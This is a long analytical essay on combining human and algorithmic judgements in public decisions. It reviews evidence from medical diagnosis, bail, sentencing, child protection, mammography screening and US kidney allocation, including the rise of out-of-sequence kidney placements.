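A public body can collect human and algorithmic judgements separately and combine them with a fixed formula, so that neither side overrules the other. Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes a study that did this with more than 2,100 medical cases, using text descriptions rather than patients. The researchers pooled diagnoses from medical professionals and five AI models. The models as a group outperformed 85% of the human diagnosticians, but mixed groups did best of all because people and models made different mistakes.

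Some arithmetic shows why it matters that the judgements are separate. Suppose a caseworker and the program each estimate the chance that an application needs investigation. Both are right on average, but each has a typical error of 20 percentage points. Call that typical error s, and let r be the correlation between their errors. The typical error of their average is then

s × √((1 + r) / 2)

If their errors are unrelated, r is 0 and the average is off by about 14 points. If the caseworker sees the program's estimate first and relies on it, r might rise to 0.8. The average is then off by 19 points, so her opinion adds almost no accuracy.

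Combining the two estimates with a formula can also improve accuracy when the person is less accurate than the program. Suppose the caseworker's typical error is 40 points, and her errors are again unrelated to the program's. A plain average would have a typical error of 22 points, which is worse than using the program alone. But if her estimate gets a fifth of the weight, the typical error falls to about 18. A person who can overrule the program decides how much weight to give her own opinion, and the hotel-review result suggests that people who are less accurate than the program give their own opinions too much.

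The drawback of a formula is that it treats every disagreement alike. Suppose the program puts the school cook's chance of needing investigation at 50%, while a caseworker who has read the school's letter puts it at 2%. If the caseworker's estimate gets a fifth of the weight, the combined estimate is about 40%. That is above the one-third limit that follows from the council's ratio of 2 to 1, so the city would investigate the cook anyway. It is better to use a formula for ordinary differences of opinion and have a separate power to override it when someone finds a decisive fact that others can check.

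Statistical combination doesn't always produce gains, although Berger and colleagues call such gains well documented. Shi and colleagues tried 260 combinations of tasks, models and confidence measures, and the best selection rule for each averaged 0.3 points below the better single source. Their rules chose one answer or the other, which works only if there is some way to tell which answer is right. The medical researchers instead pooled answers from several people and several models.

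### Professionals with a biased program

Most of these participants were not professionals in the task they were judging. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, a team led by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, studied whether professionals would correct a program that discriminates. For *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, they recruited 1,411 people who worked in human resources or banking in Italy and Germany.

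Each professional made twelve choices between two applicants for a job or a loan. The applicants were real people who had earlier done timed sums or decided how much borrowed money to pay back, and the professionals earned more if they picked someone who had done well. About a third chose without help. Another third had a "fair" program that ignored gender and nationality, and the rest had a program that strongly favoured men and slightly favoured Germans. The researchers told those with a program which kind they had.

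The professionals were no more likely to follow the fair program than the discriminatory one. Without either program, they had favoured women. That preference disappeared with the fair program and turned into a preference for men with the discriminatory one. The discriminatory program also led to worse treatment of Italians. EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) concludes that human oversight alone can't prevent discrimination and may perpetuate it.

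That conclusion is reasonable, but the experiment was a hard test. It paid participants to pick strong performers, not to be fair, and most would have earned more by following either program completely. They didn't automatically follow the advice, and even when one applicant had a much higher grade, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. In later interviews, participants put their company's interests above their own sense of fairness and asked for clearer guidance on when to overrule.

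Tschiatschek, Stamboliev and colleagues (2024) argue in *Challenging the Human-in-the-loop in Algorithmic Decision-making* that officials who review single cases can undo the aims of the policymakers who chose the algorithm. They show in a simulation that this can happen even when officials are allowed to change only a limited number of the algorithm's recommendations.

Suppose 250 of the 1,000 people flagged in the invented city were born abroad, and flags are equally accurate for everyone. If the caseworkers use all 300 clearances on people born in the country, investigators will open the files of all 250 flagged applicants born abroad but only 450 of the 750 born in the country. The overrides affect only 3% of all applications, yet they make the results of the council's even-handed rule very uneven.

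### What citizens accept

People may want a human in charge even if the human makes more mistakes. *Artificial Intelligence for EU Decision-Making* (Starke and Lünich, 2020) reports an experiment from April 2019 in which 572 members of a German-language volunteer panel read about how the European Union divides its annual budget. Everyone saw the same budget, but the last paragraph described one of three ways of deciding it: politicians alone, an algorithm alone, or an algorithm making proposals that politicians then passed. The table shows how ratings on a five-point scale differed from those for politicians alone.

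| What people rated | Algorithm proposes, politicians pass | Algorithm alone |
|---|---|---|
| Whether citizens can take part and have influence | 0.26 lower | 0.49 lower |
| Whether the process is fair and appropriate | No clear difference | 0.35 lower |
| Whether they accept the decision | No clear difference | 0.35 lower |

Keeping politicians in the process was enough to make it seem about as fair as before, but people still felt that citizens had less say. People rated citizens' say low even when politicians decided alone, at 1.9 out of 5. The text didn't mention politicians ever rejecting a proposal, so the study measured approval of a final say that politicians might never use.

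People affected by algorithmic decisions also seem to want a person involved, though the evidence is mixed. In *Towards Effective Human Intervention in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, Yurrita, Verma and colleagues (2025) interviewed 21 people who rent out property to tourists, then asked 223 people to judge a city that uses a program to find illegal holiday rentals. Participants thought a human working with the program was more capable and better-intentioned than the program alone. Their view of the decision-maker's integrity did not clearly depend on whether the program used fixed rules or statistics, or on whether its data were public. Participants who thought the decision-maker capable and honest also tended to think the process fair.

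Two earlier studies that Yurrita and colleagues review found no significant difference in perceived fairness when a human supervised a program's decisions. The human supervised every decision in one study and only the program's low-confidence decisions in the other. A third study found that involving a human could make simple decisions seem fairer.

These surveys give some support to Green's warning that a human reviewer can make a bad system look safe. A city shouldn't treat public approval as evidence that its reviewers are any good.

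### What participants didn't face

Experimenters usually give the person and the program the same facts to make the comparison fair, as the Joint Research Centre's team did deliberately. But this excludes information like the school's letter, which is the best reason to have a caseworker, so these experiments probably underestimate what a good caseworker can add. Berger and colleagues cite critics who go further and say that some studies gave participants too little information for even a perfectly rational person to find the right answer.

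The stakes were also small. In Green and Chen's experiment, a completely wrong prediction cost the participant five cents. Higher stakes might make a caseworker more careful, or might lead her to follow the score to avoid blame.

Laboratory participants also have no manager, and a bonus does not reproduce the pressure that some Polish employment advisers faced from their managers. A session of 30 or 40 cases does not show how carefully someone will read files after three years in the job.

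Survey responses are based on an even briefer encounter. *Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025) surveyed 1,201 people in Britain, who read scenarios about government operations and rated their trust in government and their sense of losing control. The median participant finished in six and a half minutes. Someone who has waited weeks for an appeal with rent unpaid may judge the program, and the people meant to check it, quite differently.

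## Field trials and court records

In a field trial, officials make real decisions and receive an algorithm's advice on a randomly chosen set of cases. The cases with and without advice should otherwise be alike on average, so a clear difference in results probably comes from the advice. Court records cover far more decisions than most field trials, but researchers have to find something in them that works like random assignment.

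### Child protection in Colorado

In one of Colorado's largest counties, teams of about five social workers meet every weekday morning to discuss calls reporting possible child abuse or neglect. They send an investigator in about 30% of cases. In *Better Together?*, Grimon and Mills (2026) report a trial of a program that gives each child a score from 1 to 20. The score predicts whether the agency will place the child in foster care within two years. The chance is below 0.5% at a score of 1 and 48% at 20. The program relies mainly on the family's history with the agency and does not use information from the call that the team is discussing.

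From November 2020 to March 2022, the program showed its scores for some families, chosen at random, and hid them for the rest. A family stayed in the same group if someone reported it again. The trial covered 4,681 children in 2,832 reports. The teams looked up available scores at least 73% of the time and were free to ignore them.

Grimon and Mills measured success with hospital records, which exist whether or not anyone investigated. The agency's own files would have been a poor measure, because the agency learns much more about the families it visits. Children in the group with scores had 21% fewer hospital admissions for injuries, about 13 per 100 children compared with 17. If the tool made no difference, chance would still produce a gap that large about 7% of the time. An index combining six kinds of hospital visit also improved by 0.05 standard deviations, and chance alone would produce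 a difference that large about 5% of the time.

The evidence is encouraging but not conclusive. All six kinds of visit became less common, but no single decline was statistically significant at the usual 5% level. The researchers had listed the six in advance but had not said how they would combine them. Their most striking result, a 60% drop in the share of children with the very worst hospital records, comes from a test they had not planned. They found no clear change in how often people reported the same children again.

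With the tool, the teams chose different children to investigate at every level of risk, but they investigated no more families than before and did not shift towards children with high scores. Investigators found injuries on about 6% of the children they visited when the team had no score, and on about 11% when it had one. Teams with a score also mentioned siblings or custody slightly more often in their notes, and used slightly more words such as "new" and "prior". Grimon and Mills think the score saved the teams from piecing together a family's history, so they could concentrate on how the new call fitted into it. The benefits were almost entirely in difficult cases, such as those that took at least 15 minutes to discuss, which supports this explanation.

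The trial also offers some evidence on race, though only 170 of the children were Black. Without the tool, the teams investigated low-scoring Black children far more often than other low-scoring children, and with it the gap nearly vanished. The tool may also have narrowed gaps in health between groups, but those estimates are too uncertain to tell. An earlier version of the paper reported them as highly significant because of a software problem, which the researchers have since corrected.

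### Could the tool have decided alone?

State law requires an investigation for some allegations whatever the score, so the trial had no group in which the program decided by itself. Grimon and Mills had to estimate how it would have done. They imagined a rule that investigates the 30% of children with the highest scores, and applied it to the children whose teams had seen no score:

1. Where the team and the rule agreed, the hospital records already show what happened.
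2. Where the team investigated and the rule would not have, they assumed that the child would have been no worse off without the visit.
3. Where the rule would have investigated and the team did not, they assumed that a visit would have reduced the harm, and tried a range of sizes for that benefit.

The second assumption favors the program, since some of those visits presumably protected a child. Even so, teams with the tool did slightly better than the program alone for any realistic assumed benefit from a visit, though the difference was within the margin of error. That result is too weak to support the claim in the paper's summary that people and the algorithm together "would outperform" automation, but because of the second assumption, the true gap is probably wider than the estimate.

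The program was also a weak point of comparison because it could not use what the caller said. Hardly anyone would propose choosing investigations without that information, and a program that could use it might do considerably better.

The county could require an investigation whenever a child scores 20. Among children with that score whom the teams chose not to investigate, harm was almost 0.6 standard deviations above average when the teams had no tool, but only 0.1 above when they had it. The requirement might have helped a county without the tool, but teams that had it were already finding most of the children with that score who were at risk of harm.

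### A bail judge in Wisconsin

In Dane County, Wisconsin, a judge decides whether someone who has just been arrested can leave on a signature bond (a promise to return to court) or must deposit cash bail. Imai, Jiang and colleagues (2020) describe a trial there in *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making*. Clerks calculated the Public Safety Assessment, a risk score based on age and criminal history, for every case. A second formula turned the score into a recommendation. The clerks gave the judge a printout of the results only if the case number was even.

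In *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024) compare the judge's decisions with the recommendations. The table combines figures from the two papers.

| | Judge did not see the score | Judge saw the score |
|---|---|---|
| Cases | 943 | 948 |
| Judge agreed with the recommendation | 69.9% | 75.5% |
| Defendants given a signature bond | 705 | 705 |
| Of these, missed a court date | 218 | 221 |
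| Of these, missed none | 487 | 484 |

The judge would have agreed with most of the recommendations without seeing them, and seeing them raised agreement by less than six percentage points. An auditor who saw only the right-hand column might think that the judge relied heavily on the score.

The judge's error rate was also little different with the score. On the figures in the table, seeing it raised the share of wrong decisions by less than one percentage point, which could easily be chance. Selective outcomes make errors hard to count, but because the cases were split at random, both groups should contain about the same share of people who would turn up in court without paying anything. If the judge gives signature bonds to fewer of those people in one group, that group must contain correspondingly more people who paid needlessly. Researchers can therefore compare the errors in the two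 groups without knowing the total in either.

Ben-Michael and colleagues also estimate that the recommendations alone would have produced more errors than the judge did, mainly because they were stricter. The formula recommended cash bail for 36% of defendants, while the judge imposed it on 25%. Their error rate counts needless bail as heavily as a missed court date or a new crime, so it penalises a strict rule. Imai and colleagues found that the recommendations might make sense in a place that considers a new crime serious enough. The result therefore partly reflects where the county set its threshold, and is weaker evidence of how well the score ranks people by risk.

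The trial involved a single judge, and these figures come from its first year. The judge saw scores in half of the cases and may have learned from them how to assess the other half. That would make the scores look less useful than they were.

### Breast screening in Sweden

A much larger trial, in medicine, included about 106,000 women. For half of them, two radiologists read each mammogram, as is normal in Sweden. For the other half, an AI program first scored each image for risk. One radiologist then read most images with the program's help, and two read the riskiest. Gommers and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, report that screening with AI caught 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% without it, and raised no more false alarms. Earlier results from the trial showed that using AI reduced the number of readings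 by 44%.

To calculate those percentages, the researchers needed to know which cancers the radiologists had missed, so they counted women diagnosed before their next screening was due. Such cancers were 12% less common in the AI group, but the difference was not statistically significant.

Those figures imply that for every 100 cancers in the group without AI, radiologists found about 74 at screening and 26 appeared later. If 12% fewer appeared later in the AI group, that makes about 23. Those 23 are 19.5% of the group's cancers, so the total is about 118, and radiologists with AI found about 95 of them at screening. They caught 21 more cancers at screening, but only three fewer appeared before the next screening. Some of the other 18 were probably dangerous cancers caught a year or two early. Others may have been growing so slowly that they would never have harmed anyone, and treating those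 does harm. Only longer follow-up can show how many there were of each kind.

Radiologists and the program look at the same image, so the trial suggests that people can gain from an algorithm even when they have little information that it lacks. The trial doesn't show that radiologists improve on the program, because no group of women had their images read by the program alone.

### Sixty-two judges and a rota

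The bail judges studied by Angelova and colleagues saw an algorithm's recommendation in every case, so the researchers could not compare decisions made with and without it. Instead, they compared strict and lenient judges, as the invented city could with its caseworkers. The comparison was possible because about 60 judges took turns in a court that sat day and night, and among people arrested at about the same time and place, chance largely determined which judge each person got.

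The researchers estimated, for example, how many defendants would have missed court or faced a new arrest if the court had released everyone the algorithm recommended releasing, a little over 80% of defendants. The judges jailed some of those people, so how they would have behaved on release is unknown. But some judges jailed many of them and others hardly any. The researchers plotted each judge's release rate for this group against the misconduct rate, meaning the share of released defendants who missed court or faced a new arrest. They drew a line through the points and extended it to a release rate of 100%, which gave an estimated misconduct rate of 13.8% if the algorithm had decided. They repeated this with other cut-offs until they could compare every judge with the algorithm at the same release rate.

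Extending a line beyond the data is risky, but this one didn't have to go far because some judges released nearly everyone with a low score. In another version of the analysis, the researchers stopped the line at the most lenient judge and allowed for the best and worst possible behaviour by the remaining defendants. At least 87% of judges still did worse than the algorithm.

In the main analysis of 37,855 cases and 62 judges, the figure was 90%. The judges overrode the algorithm in 18% of cases. They released 54% of the defendants it recommended detaining and jailed 12% of those it recommended releasing. On average, these overrides raised misconduct among released defendants by 2.4 percentage points compared with the algorithm. An estimated 69% of judges would have done better by picking defendants at random.

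That last figure is surprising but consistent with the overall numbers. Of the defendants whom the judges released, 15.9% committed misconduct. The estimated rate if the judges had released everybody is 14.7%. Since they released 83% of defendants, these rates imply that only about 9% of the people they jailed would have committed misconduct if released. This calculation is rough, and a small error in the 14.7% would change the result a lot. But if it is even nearly right, the jailed defendants were on the whole safer to release than the defendants the judges did release.

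The other 10% of judges did better than the algorithm. Given the margin of error, that share could be anywhere from almost none to about a fifth, and the researchers can't reliably identify which judges belong to it. But judges who did well in the first half of their cases tended to do well in the second half, which would be unlikely if they had only been lucky. The algorithm was a fairly simple points system. Only about 5% of judges did better than a more sophisticated program that the researchers built.

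### What the better judges did

The better judges used the recorded facts much as the other judges did. They overrode the algorithm about as often, and at similar levels of risk. They seem to have differed in how they used information that the algorithm lacked.

In a survey, the better judges said they gave more weight to mental health, drug use and whether a defendant could afford bail, and the weaker judges to demographic facts, including race. Their decisions were consistent with these answers. The better judges were about ten percentage points less likely to set money bail, nine points more likely to impose conditions about drugs or alcohol, and thirteen points more likely to order supervision.

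Some of this advantage may come from judges changing outcomes rather than predicting them. If a judge orders drug treatment, the defendant may stay out of trouble because of the treatment, which would make the judge look like a good forecaster. An algorithm that only chooses between release and detention can't change outcomes in this way.

The weaker judges' decisions were also noisy, meaning that they varied with events unrelated to the defendant. Sometimes a judge heard the case of someone accused of a serious violent crime while on release from an earlier arrest, usually after a different judge had released them. Over their next four shifts, the weaker judges released other defendants about six percentage points less often, so a defendant could spend weeks in jail because of a stranger's alleged crime. The better judges' release rates did not clearly change.

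Experience, politics and a law degree did not predict which judges did better, but former police officers were less likely to be among the better judges. A court that wanted to give its best judges more discretion would therefore have to measure their results rather than rely on their CVs.

### When the score stays the same and the advice changes

Someone has to decide which risk scores mean release, and that decision can have an effect separate from that of the score itself. *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2025) isolates this effect using a policy change in Kentucky, where judges already had a risk score for each defendant. In June 2011, a new policy added a recommendation not to set money bail for anyone with low or moderate risk. According to the Minneapolis Fed's *Who decides?*, that meant a score of 13 or below out of 24.

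The new policy of June 2011 did not change how the scores were calculated. Albright compared defendants just below the cutoff with those just above it, before and after the policy took effect. The two groups were almost equally risky, but under the policy only those below the cutoff received a lenient recommendation. After accounting for judges who began using the scores only because the policy required it, Albright found that the recommendation made lenient decisions 30% to 40% more common in these borderline cases.

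Albright thinks judges became more lenient because the recommendation protects them from blame. If a judge releases someone without bail and that person commits a crime, the judge can now point to the recommendation. Her evidence is consistent with this, since lenient decisions became more common even for people facing minor charges with no risk factors, for whom the score gave judges no new information. But judges might also have complied because they took the recommendation as a sign of what the state wanted from them.

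The effect on releases was smaller. The American Constitution Society (2018), a legal organisation, reports that the release rate for low- and moderate-risk defendants in Kentucky rose from 63% to 67%. If judges had followed every recommendation, it would have risen by 37 percentage points. The increase may have been small partly because some defendants who had to pay bail before the change could afford it and would have been released anyway.

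The cut-off matters to a body like the invented city's council even if officials can ignore it. If the department raises it from 60 points to 65 without telling anyone, caseworkers will treat an applicant with 62 points differently, although nothing about that applicant has changed.

### Sentencing in Virginia

In *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, Stevenson and Doleac (2024) studied what happened when Virginia gave judges risk scores for sentencing. They report that judges gave longer sentences to people with high scores and shorter ones to people with low scores. They found no robust evidence that this reduced reoffending, and judges seemed to use the scores less over time.

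Age was part of the reason. Young people reoffend more often, so youth raises the score. Judges have long treated youth as a reason for mercy because they think young people are less to blame, and they kept doing so after the scores arrived. Sentencing judges, unlike the bail judges in Angelova's study, may consider blame as well as risk, so this is the omitted payoff problem again. If Virginia wants judges to stop being lenient to the young, its legislature should say so openly rather than leave that choice to a risk score.

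### Judges facing an election

In *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024) studied 38,953 bail hearings, comparing 17 judges who faced re-election in 2017 with 38 who did not. They found that judges up for re-election became much more likely to follow a recommendation to detain just before the vote, then went back to normal shortly afterwards. Pretrial misconduct by defendants hardly changed.

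The lack of change in misconduct does not rule out a small gain in safety. The algorithm recommended detention for only 20% of defendants. If judges jailed an extra tenth of those, they would detain two more people per 100 defendants. If three in ten of these people would have misbehaved, the extra detention would prevent about 0.6 incidents per 100 defendants, which is hard to detect with 17 judges. But on these assumptions, judges would have jailed more than two people who would not have misbehaved for each one who would have.

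The study suggests that voters' attention can push officials towards needless detention, the error voters don't see. A nervous judge can also use a recommendation to detain to deflect blame, which fits Albright's explanation.

The study is much less informative about democratic override. Nobody in it voted on the algorithm, changed its threshold or published its error rates. The pressure fell on judges deciding single cases, whereas a council changes a rule for everybody. A council could still face the same pressure, and might tighten a fraud rule a month before an election. The study gives good reason to keep elected politicians out of individual cases and some reason to delay rule changes until after an election, but little reason to take control of the rule away from the council.

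### Why child protection and bail point different ways

The social workers apparently improved on their algorithm, while most of the bail judges in Angelova's study did worse than theirs. The findings conflict partly because the studies made different comparisons. The Colorado trial mainly compared people who had a tool with people who didn't. Angelova and colleagues compared judges who had a tool with the tool alone, and have no results for judges without it. In laboratory experiments, people with AI usually do better than people alone but worse than whichever performs better alone, the person or the AI, so both findings could be true of the same office.

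The accuracy of the tools doesn't explain much, because it varies much less than the jobs do. One common measure of accuracy is the chance that a tool gives a higher score to someone who goes on to have the bad outcome than to someone who doesn't. A coin toss would score 0.5 and a perfect tool 1. The Colorado tool scored 0.76. A review of six American pretrial tools, cited by Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, found values from 0.64 to 0.73.

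| | Child protection teams in Colorado | Bail judges in Angelova's study |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides | About five people, who have to agree | One judge |
| What only people can use | What the caller has just said | Details in a written report, such as mental illness |
| What the algorithm predicts | Placement in foster care within two years | Missing court or a new arrest |
| What it recommends | Nothing | Release or detention |
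| What stops people playing safe | There are too few investigators to visit everyone | Very little |

Team discussion is an uncertain explanation. A group can cancel out one member's bad mood or recent shock, but pooling opinions helps most when people judge separately, and social workers who talk to each other don't. Grimon and Mills found no clear sign that larger teams prevented more harm, though they did seem to treat some groups more equally. The study had no workers deciding alone to compare with the teams.

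The evidence that private information matters is stronger. The county deliberately kept the tool narrow and trained its workers to understand that it summarised the past and left out the present call, so they knew exactly what they could add. The bail judges had fewer chances to discover private information. They generally decided from a written report before the hearing, which lasted less than five minutes, and they rarely questioned the defendant there. The Dane County judge had a police officer's account of the arrest and sometimes heard about the defendant's job and family, and did better than the recommendations.

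The tools also predicted different things. Bail judges in Angelova's study were supposed to consider only the risk of misconduct, which was exactly what their algorithm predicted, so they could add little except better predictions. The Colorado tool predicted a child's risk of entering foster care, which is only loosely related to whether a visit would help. Of the children with the highest score, 30% had already had an investigation in the previous year, and another might have achieved nothing. Social workers could fully accept the score and still have a good reason to send the investigator elsewhere.

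Incentives may matter just as much. A bail judge who releases the wrong person takes the blame alone, and can avoid it by jailing more people. A child protection team shares the blame, and can't protect itself by investigating every family because the county doesn't have the staff. It has to decide which families most need a visit, and a score that summarises their history helps with that.

The two settings differ in all these ways at once, so the existing studies can't separate the effects. An agency could learn more by varying one difference at a time. The invented city could send some flagged files, chosen at random, to a team of three caseworkers and the rest to one caseworker each, with the points table and letters enclosed in both cases. If the teams cleared more of the wrong flags and no more of the right ones, the city would know that discussion helps, and could work out whether it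 is worth paying three people to read each file.

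## Kidney allocation in the United States

Kidney patients in the United States helped write the rule that ranks them for a transplant. Anyone can read the rule, and a separate body analyses its results. Professionals can depart from it in individual cases, and they did this far more often each year between 2020 and 2024.

About 90,000 people are waiting for a kidney, and surgeons transplant roughly 20,000 a year from donors who have died. When a donor becomes available, a nonprofit called an organ procurement organisation enters the donor's details into a national computer system, which lists the compatible patients in order. As Yu, Husain and colleagues (2026) explain in *Expedited Transplant Allocation Using a Paired Kidney Cohort*, a patient's place depends mainly on waiting time. Children, patients near the donor and patients whose immune systems would reject most kidneys get extra priority.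 The order also depends on a quality index from 0% to 100%, with lower numbers for kidneys likely to last longer. The index puts each kidney in one of four bands, each with its own priorities.

The organisation offers the kidney to the hospital of the patient at the top of the list. According to *Organ Transplantation* (2026), a report by the GAO, Congress's audit office, surgeons there generally have an hour to accept provisionally or refuse, and each later hospital has 30 minutes. Surgeons can refuse a kidney that doesn't suit their patient, so the rule already lets them act on private information. But ten refusals in a row would take five and a half hours if each hospital used all its time.

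### Ten years of argument over the rule

The public first helped to ration kidney treatment in Seattle, long before software did. In 1960 a doctor there, Belding Scribner, invented a tube that made long-term dialysis possible, but he had only four machines. David Robinson, who wrote *Voices in the Code* about the kidney rule, tells the story in the Russell Sage Foundation's *RSF Author David G. Robinson Discusses His New Book*. Scribner thought doctors were not the only experts on ethics, so he had a group of local people, including a minister, a housewife and a banker, choose the patients. The group shut down after an outcry over its lack of clear rules and its reported preference for men with families and jobs. In the early 1970s Congress removed the need to choose by paying for everyone's dialysis. It couldn't do the same with kidneys, which became a national resource to share out once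 a drug introduced in the early 1980s made transplants between strangers practical.

The early computer system sometimes gave a young donor's kidney to someone who was unlikely to live long. Stanford HAI's *Evolution of an Algorithm* (2020), a report of a talk by Robinson, says that the nonprofit running the system began to rewrite the allocation rule in 2003. It first considered giving each kidney to whoever would gain the most years of life. Many doctors liked this idea because it valued a year of life equally for everyone.

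Suppose a kidney would give one patient ten extra years and another nine. Under a rule that strictly maximises life-years, the first patient always gets it. With more than four people waiting for every kidney, the second might never get one. A similar proposal in 2008 would have excluded many older patients. It would also have counted poor health against people who were ill partly because they had lacked good medical care. Robinson notes that kidney failure is three or four times as common among Black Americans as among white Americans.

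The next proposal gave the youngest fifth of kidneys to the youngest fifth of patients, and matched the rest to patients within 15 years of the donor's age. Federal officials argued that this broke the Age Discrimination Act. A patient with an inherited kidney disease pointed out that it was also unfair to people who had kept their kidneys working longer through healthy habits, because they would be older when they needed a transplant and would rank lower.

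Analysts simulated the effects of proposals and published their forecasts, so patients could see how a change would affect them. The Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN), which sets the rules for sharing organs, gave the public twelve weeks to comment on its *Proposal to Substantially Revise the National Kidney Allocation System* (2012). The new rule, a compromise, took effect on 4 December 2014. The youngest and healthiest kidneys go to the youngest and healthiest patients, but everyone on the list keeps some chance of receiving a kidney.

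It is hard to tell how much the public changed the result. Robinson says the network rejected the life-years plan as unfair after it held public meetings, but the age-matching plan also faced a legal objection from the government. By the time of his 2020 talk, he had studied the documents and interviewed ten experts, including the surgeon who chaired the drafting committee, but people who ran the process may remember it as more open than patients do.

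Robinson admires the process but not everything about the system. The rule ranks only people who are already on the list, and hospitals have a reason to keep risky patients off it, because the government can shut down a transplant centre with poor results. One surgeon said at a meeting Robinson attended, "I can't afford to be a 95% surgeon in a 97% world". When Robinson gave the interview, the government paid for only three years of the drugs that stop the body rejecting a kidney. After that, some patients couldn't afford them, lost the transplant and rejoined the list. He also warns that a score can be a "moral anesthetic" that hides a painful choice behind a number, though he thinks people sometimes need such an anesthetic to choose at all.

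### Changing the rule for everyone

The long debate over age and fairness drew attention away from geography. The old allocation territories were so uneven that waiting times could be 20 times longer in one than in another. In 2017 Miriam Holman, a New York resident who urgently needed a lung, sued over the boundaries. A lung donated just across the border in New Jersey would have gone to somebody there, even if that person needed it less. The network later replaced the territories with circles around the donor's hospital. Kidney allocation switched to circles with a radius of 250 nautical miles in March 2021.

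Other corrections dealt with race. The 2014 rule began counting waiting time from the start of dialysis, which helped patients who had joined the list late. In 2023 the network restored waiting time that Black patients had lost because a common test of kidney function used a different formula for them.

Until October 2024, the quality index also treated a kidney from a Black donor as likely to fail sooner. The network's Minority Affairs Committee objected that race is a poor proxy for genetics, and the network removed race from the index, along with hepatitis C, which doctors can now treat. *Impact of the 2024 Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network Kidney Donor Profile* (He, Thomas and Reed, 2026) compares the years before and after the change. Black donors' share of kidneys in the best band rose from 6.9% to 16.9%. Surgeons transplanted 71.5% of all kidneys from Black donors, up from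 66.9%.

Within each band, however, surgeons used a smaller share of Black donors' kidneys than before, although the drop was statistically significant in only two of the four. He and colleagues suggest that surgeons may still judge a kidney less favorably because its donor was Black. The movement of kidneys between bands could also produce this pattern on its own. The kidneys that moved to a better band were probably weaker than those already in it and stronger than those they left behind. The share used would then fall in both bands even if surgeons judged every kidney as before.

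### Skipping the list

A procurement organisation can also stop working down the list and offer a kidney to a hospital that it expects to accept it. The hospital can then give the kidney to any of its patients. This is called out-of-sequence allocation. The surgeons of the patients who are skipped may not know that a kidney was available.

Organisations placed 328 kidneys out of sequence in 2020, or roughly 2% of kidney transplants from deceased donors. By 2024 they placed 4,595, or 22.6%. They also began skipping patients much earlier in the list, typically at the 466th patient in 2020 and the 29th in 2024.

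The usual defence of skipping is that it prevents waste. Kidneys deteriorate on ice, and nearly a third of those that surgeons remove from donors are never transplanted. *Fixing a Mismatch*, an article arguing for closer age-matching, says that most surgeons would rather transplant an older kidney locally than wait hours while distant hospitals turn it down.

The government also put pressure on organisations. The Congressional Research Service's *Organ Procurement and Transplantation* describes recent federal measures used to judge them on how many organs they recover and how many of those surgeons transplant. Researchers have blamed the rise in skipping on these measures and on the 2021 circles, according to *The impact of simultaneous batch turn downs and targeted kidney utilization decisions*. The circles were meant to make the list fairer, but they brought more distant hospitals into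 each search. This made it harder to place a kidney quickly and may have encouraged organisations to abandon the list.

### Did skipping save kidneys?

In 2024, 4,595 kidneys were placed out of sequence. Skipping the list gave one more person a transplant for each of these kidneys that would otherwise have gone unused. For the rest, it only changed who got one. The number that would have gone unused is somewhere between none and all of them, but nobody can work it out from the records, because nobody knows what would have happened to each kidney if the organisation had kept to the list. This is another form of the problem of selective outcomes.

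Yu and colleagues studied 4,313 donors who gave one kidney in sequence and the other out of sequence. Two kidneys from the same person are usually of similar quality, so it is hard to argue that the second was too poor to place normally. An organisation worried about finding a willing hospital could have returned to the one that took the first kidney, but only 14% of the second kidneys went there. The second kidneys also spent longer in cold storage, typically 24 hours compared with 19 for the first.

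This is good evidence that quality doesn't explain many of the overrides, but it doesn't prove they were unnecessary. One kidney of a pair can have damage that the national data don't record. A hospital may not want to take the same risk twice. The extra hours on ice could have been the reason for skipping the list as well as the result of it.

Trends over time are less informative. OPTN's *Allocation Out of Sequence (AOOS)* points out that more organs went unused as skipping increased, but both could have increased because organisations were recovering more organs that were hard to place. Data from He and colleagues show that skipping later fell, from 20.2% of kidney transplants to 16.8% in the year to October 2025, while the share of recovered kidneys that surgeons used rose from about 70% to 72%. About 1,000 fewer kidneys went unused. Organisations also recovered about 1,200 fewer, and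 if the kidneys they no longer recovered were mostly poor ones, the share used would have risen regardless of skipping.

Skipping fell unevenly. In the worst band, where surgeons use only about a third of kidneys, organisations still skipped the list for about 30% of transplants. In the best band, where surgeons use about 97%, skipping fell from 8% to 5.6%. Organisations thus cut back on skipping where the risk of waste gave them the least justification for it.

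An experiment could settle the question. The network allows trials of faster placement, and in September 2025 a committee recommended extending them to the end of 2026. If a trial randomly assigned hard-to-place kidneys to faster or standard placement, the network could compare how many in each group went unused.

### Who gained and who lost

The table compares the people who received the two kidneys from those 4,313 donors.

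| | Kidney placed in sequence | Kidney placed out of sequence |
|---|---|---|
| Typical place on the list | 9th | 462nd |
| Typical time on dialysis, for those who had started | 4.7 years | 2.7 years |
| Had a transplant before needing dialysis | 10% | 17% |
| Black | 40% | 32% |
| White | 51% | 55% |
| Women | 43% | 34% |
| Had private insurance | 23% | 29% |

Some of this is inevitable, because a list based mainly on waiting time puts long-waiting patients at the top, and almost any departure from it will favour people who have waited less. But the differences in race, sex and insurance are harder to justify. Survival was about the same for both groups, so there is no sign that the organisations were finding patients who would benefit more.

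In *Recipient Selection and Outcomes After Out‐of‐Sequence Kidney Allocation*, Parajuli, Leverson and colleagues (2026) studied 498 transplants at the University of Wisconsin. The 89 patients who received out-of-sequence kidneys were older and had waited about 400 fewer days than the other recipients, but the two groups did not differ by race or sex. The surgeons say they tried to match these kidneys to suitable patients, which could be sensible because an older patient needs a kidney to last for fewer years. With only 89 out-of-sequence recipients, however, the study could easily have missed a moderate difference between the groups.

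Neither study reports the skipped patients' losses. A patient who is skipped may get another kidney next month or die on dialysis, and can't appeal against a decision they never hear about. Even if they do hear, nobody can take the kidney back once a surgeon has implanted it. The procurement organisation has no formal right to set aside the list, but in practice its decision about who gets the kidney is final.

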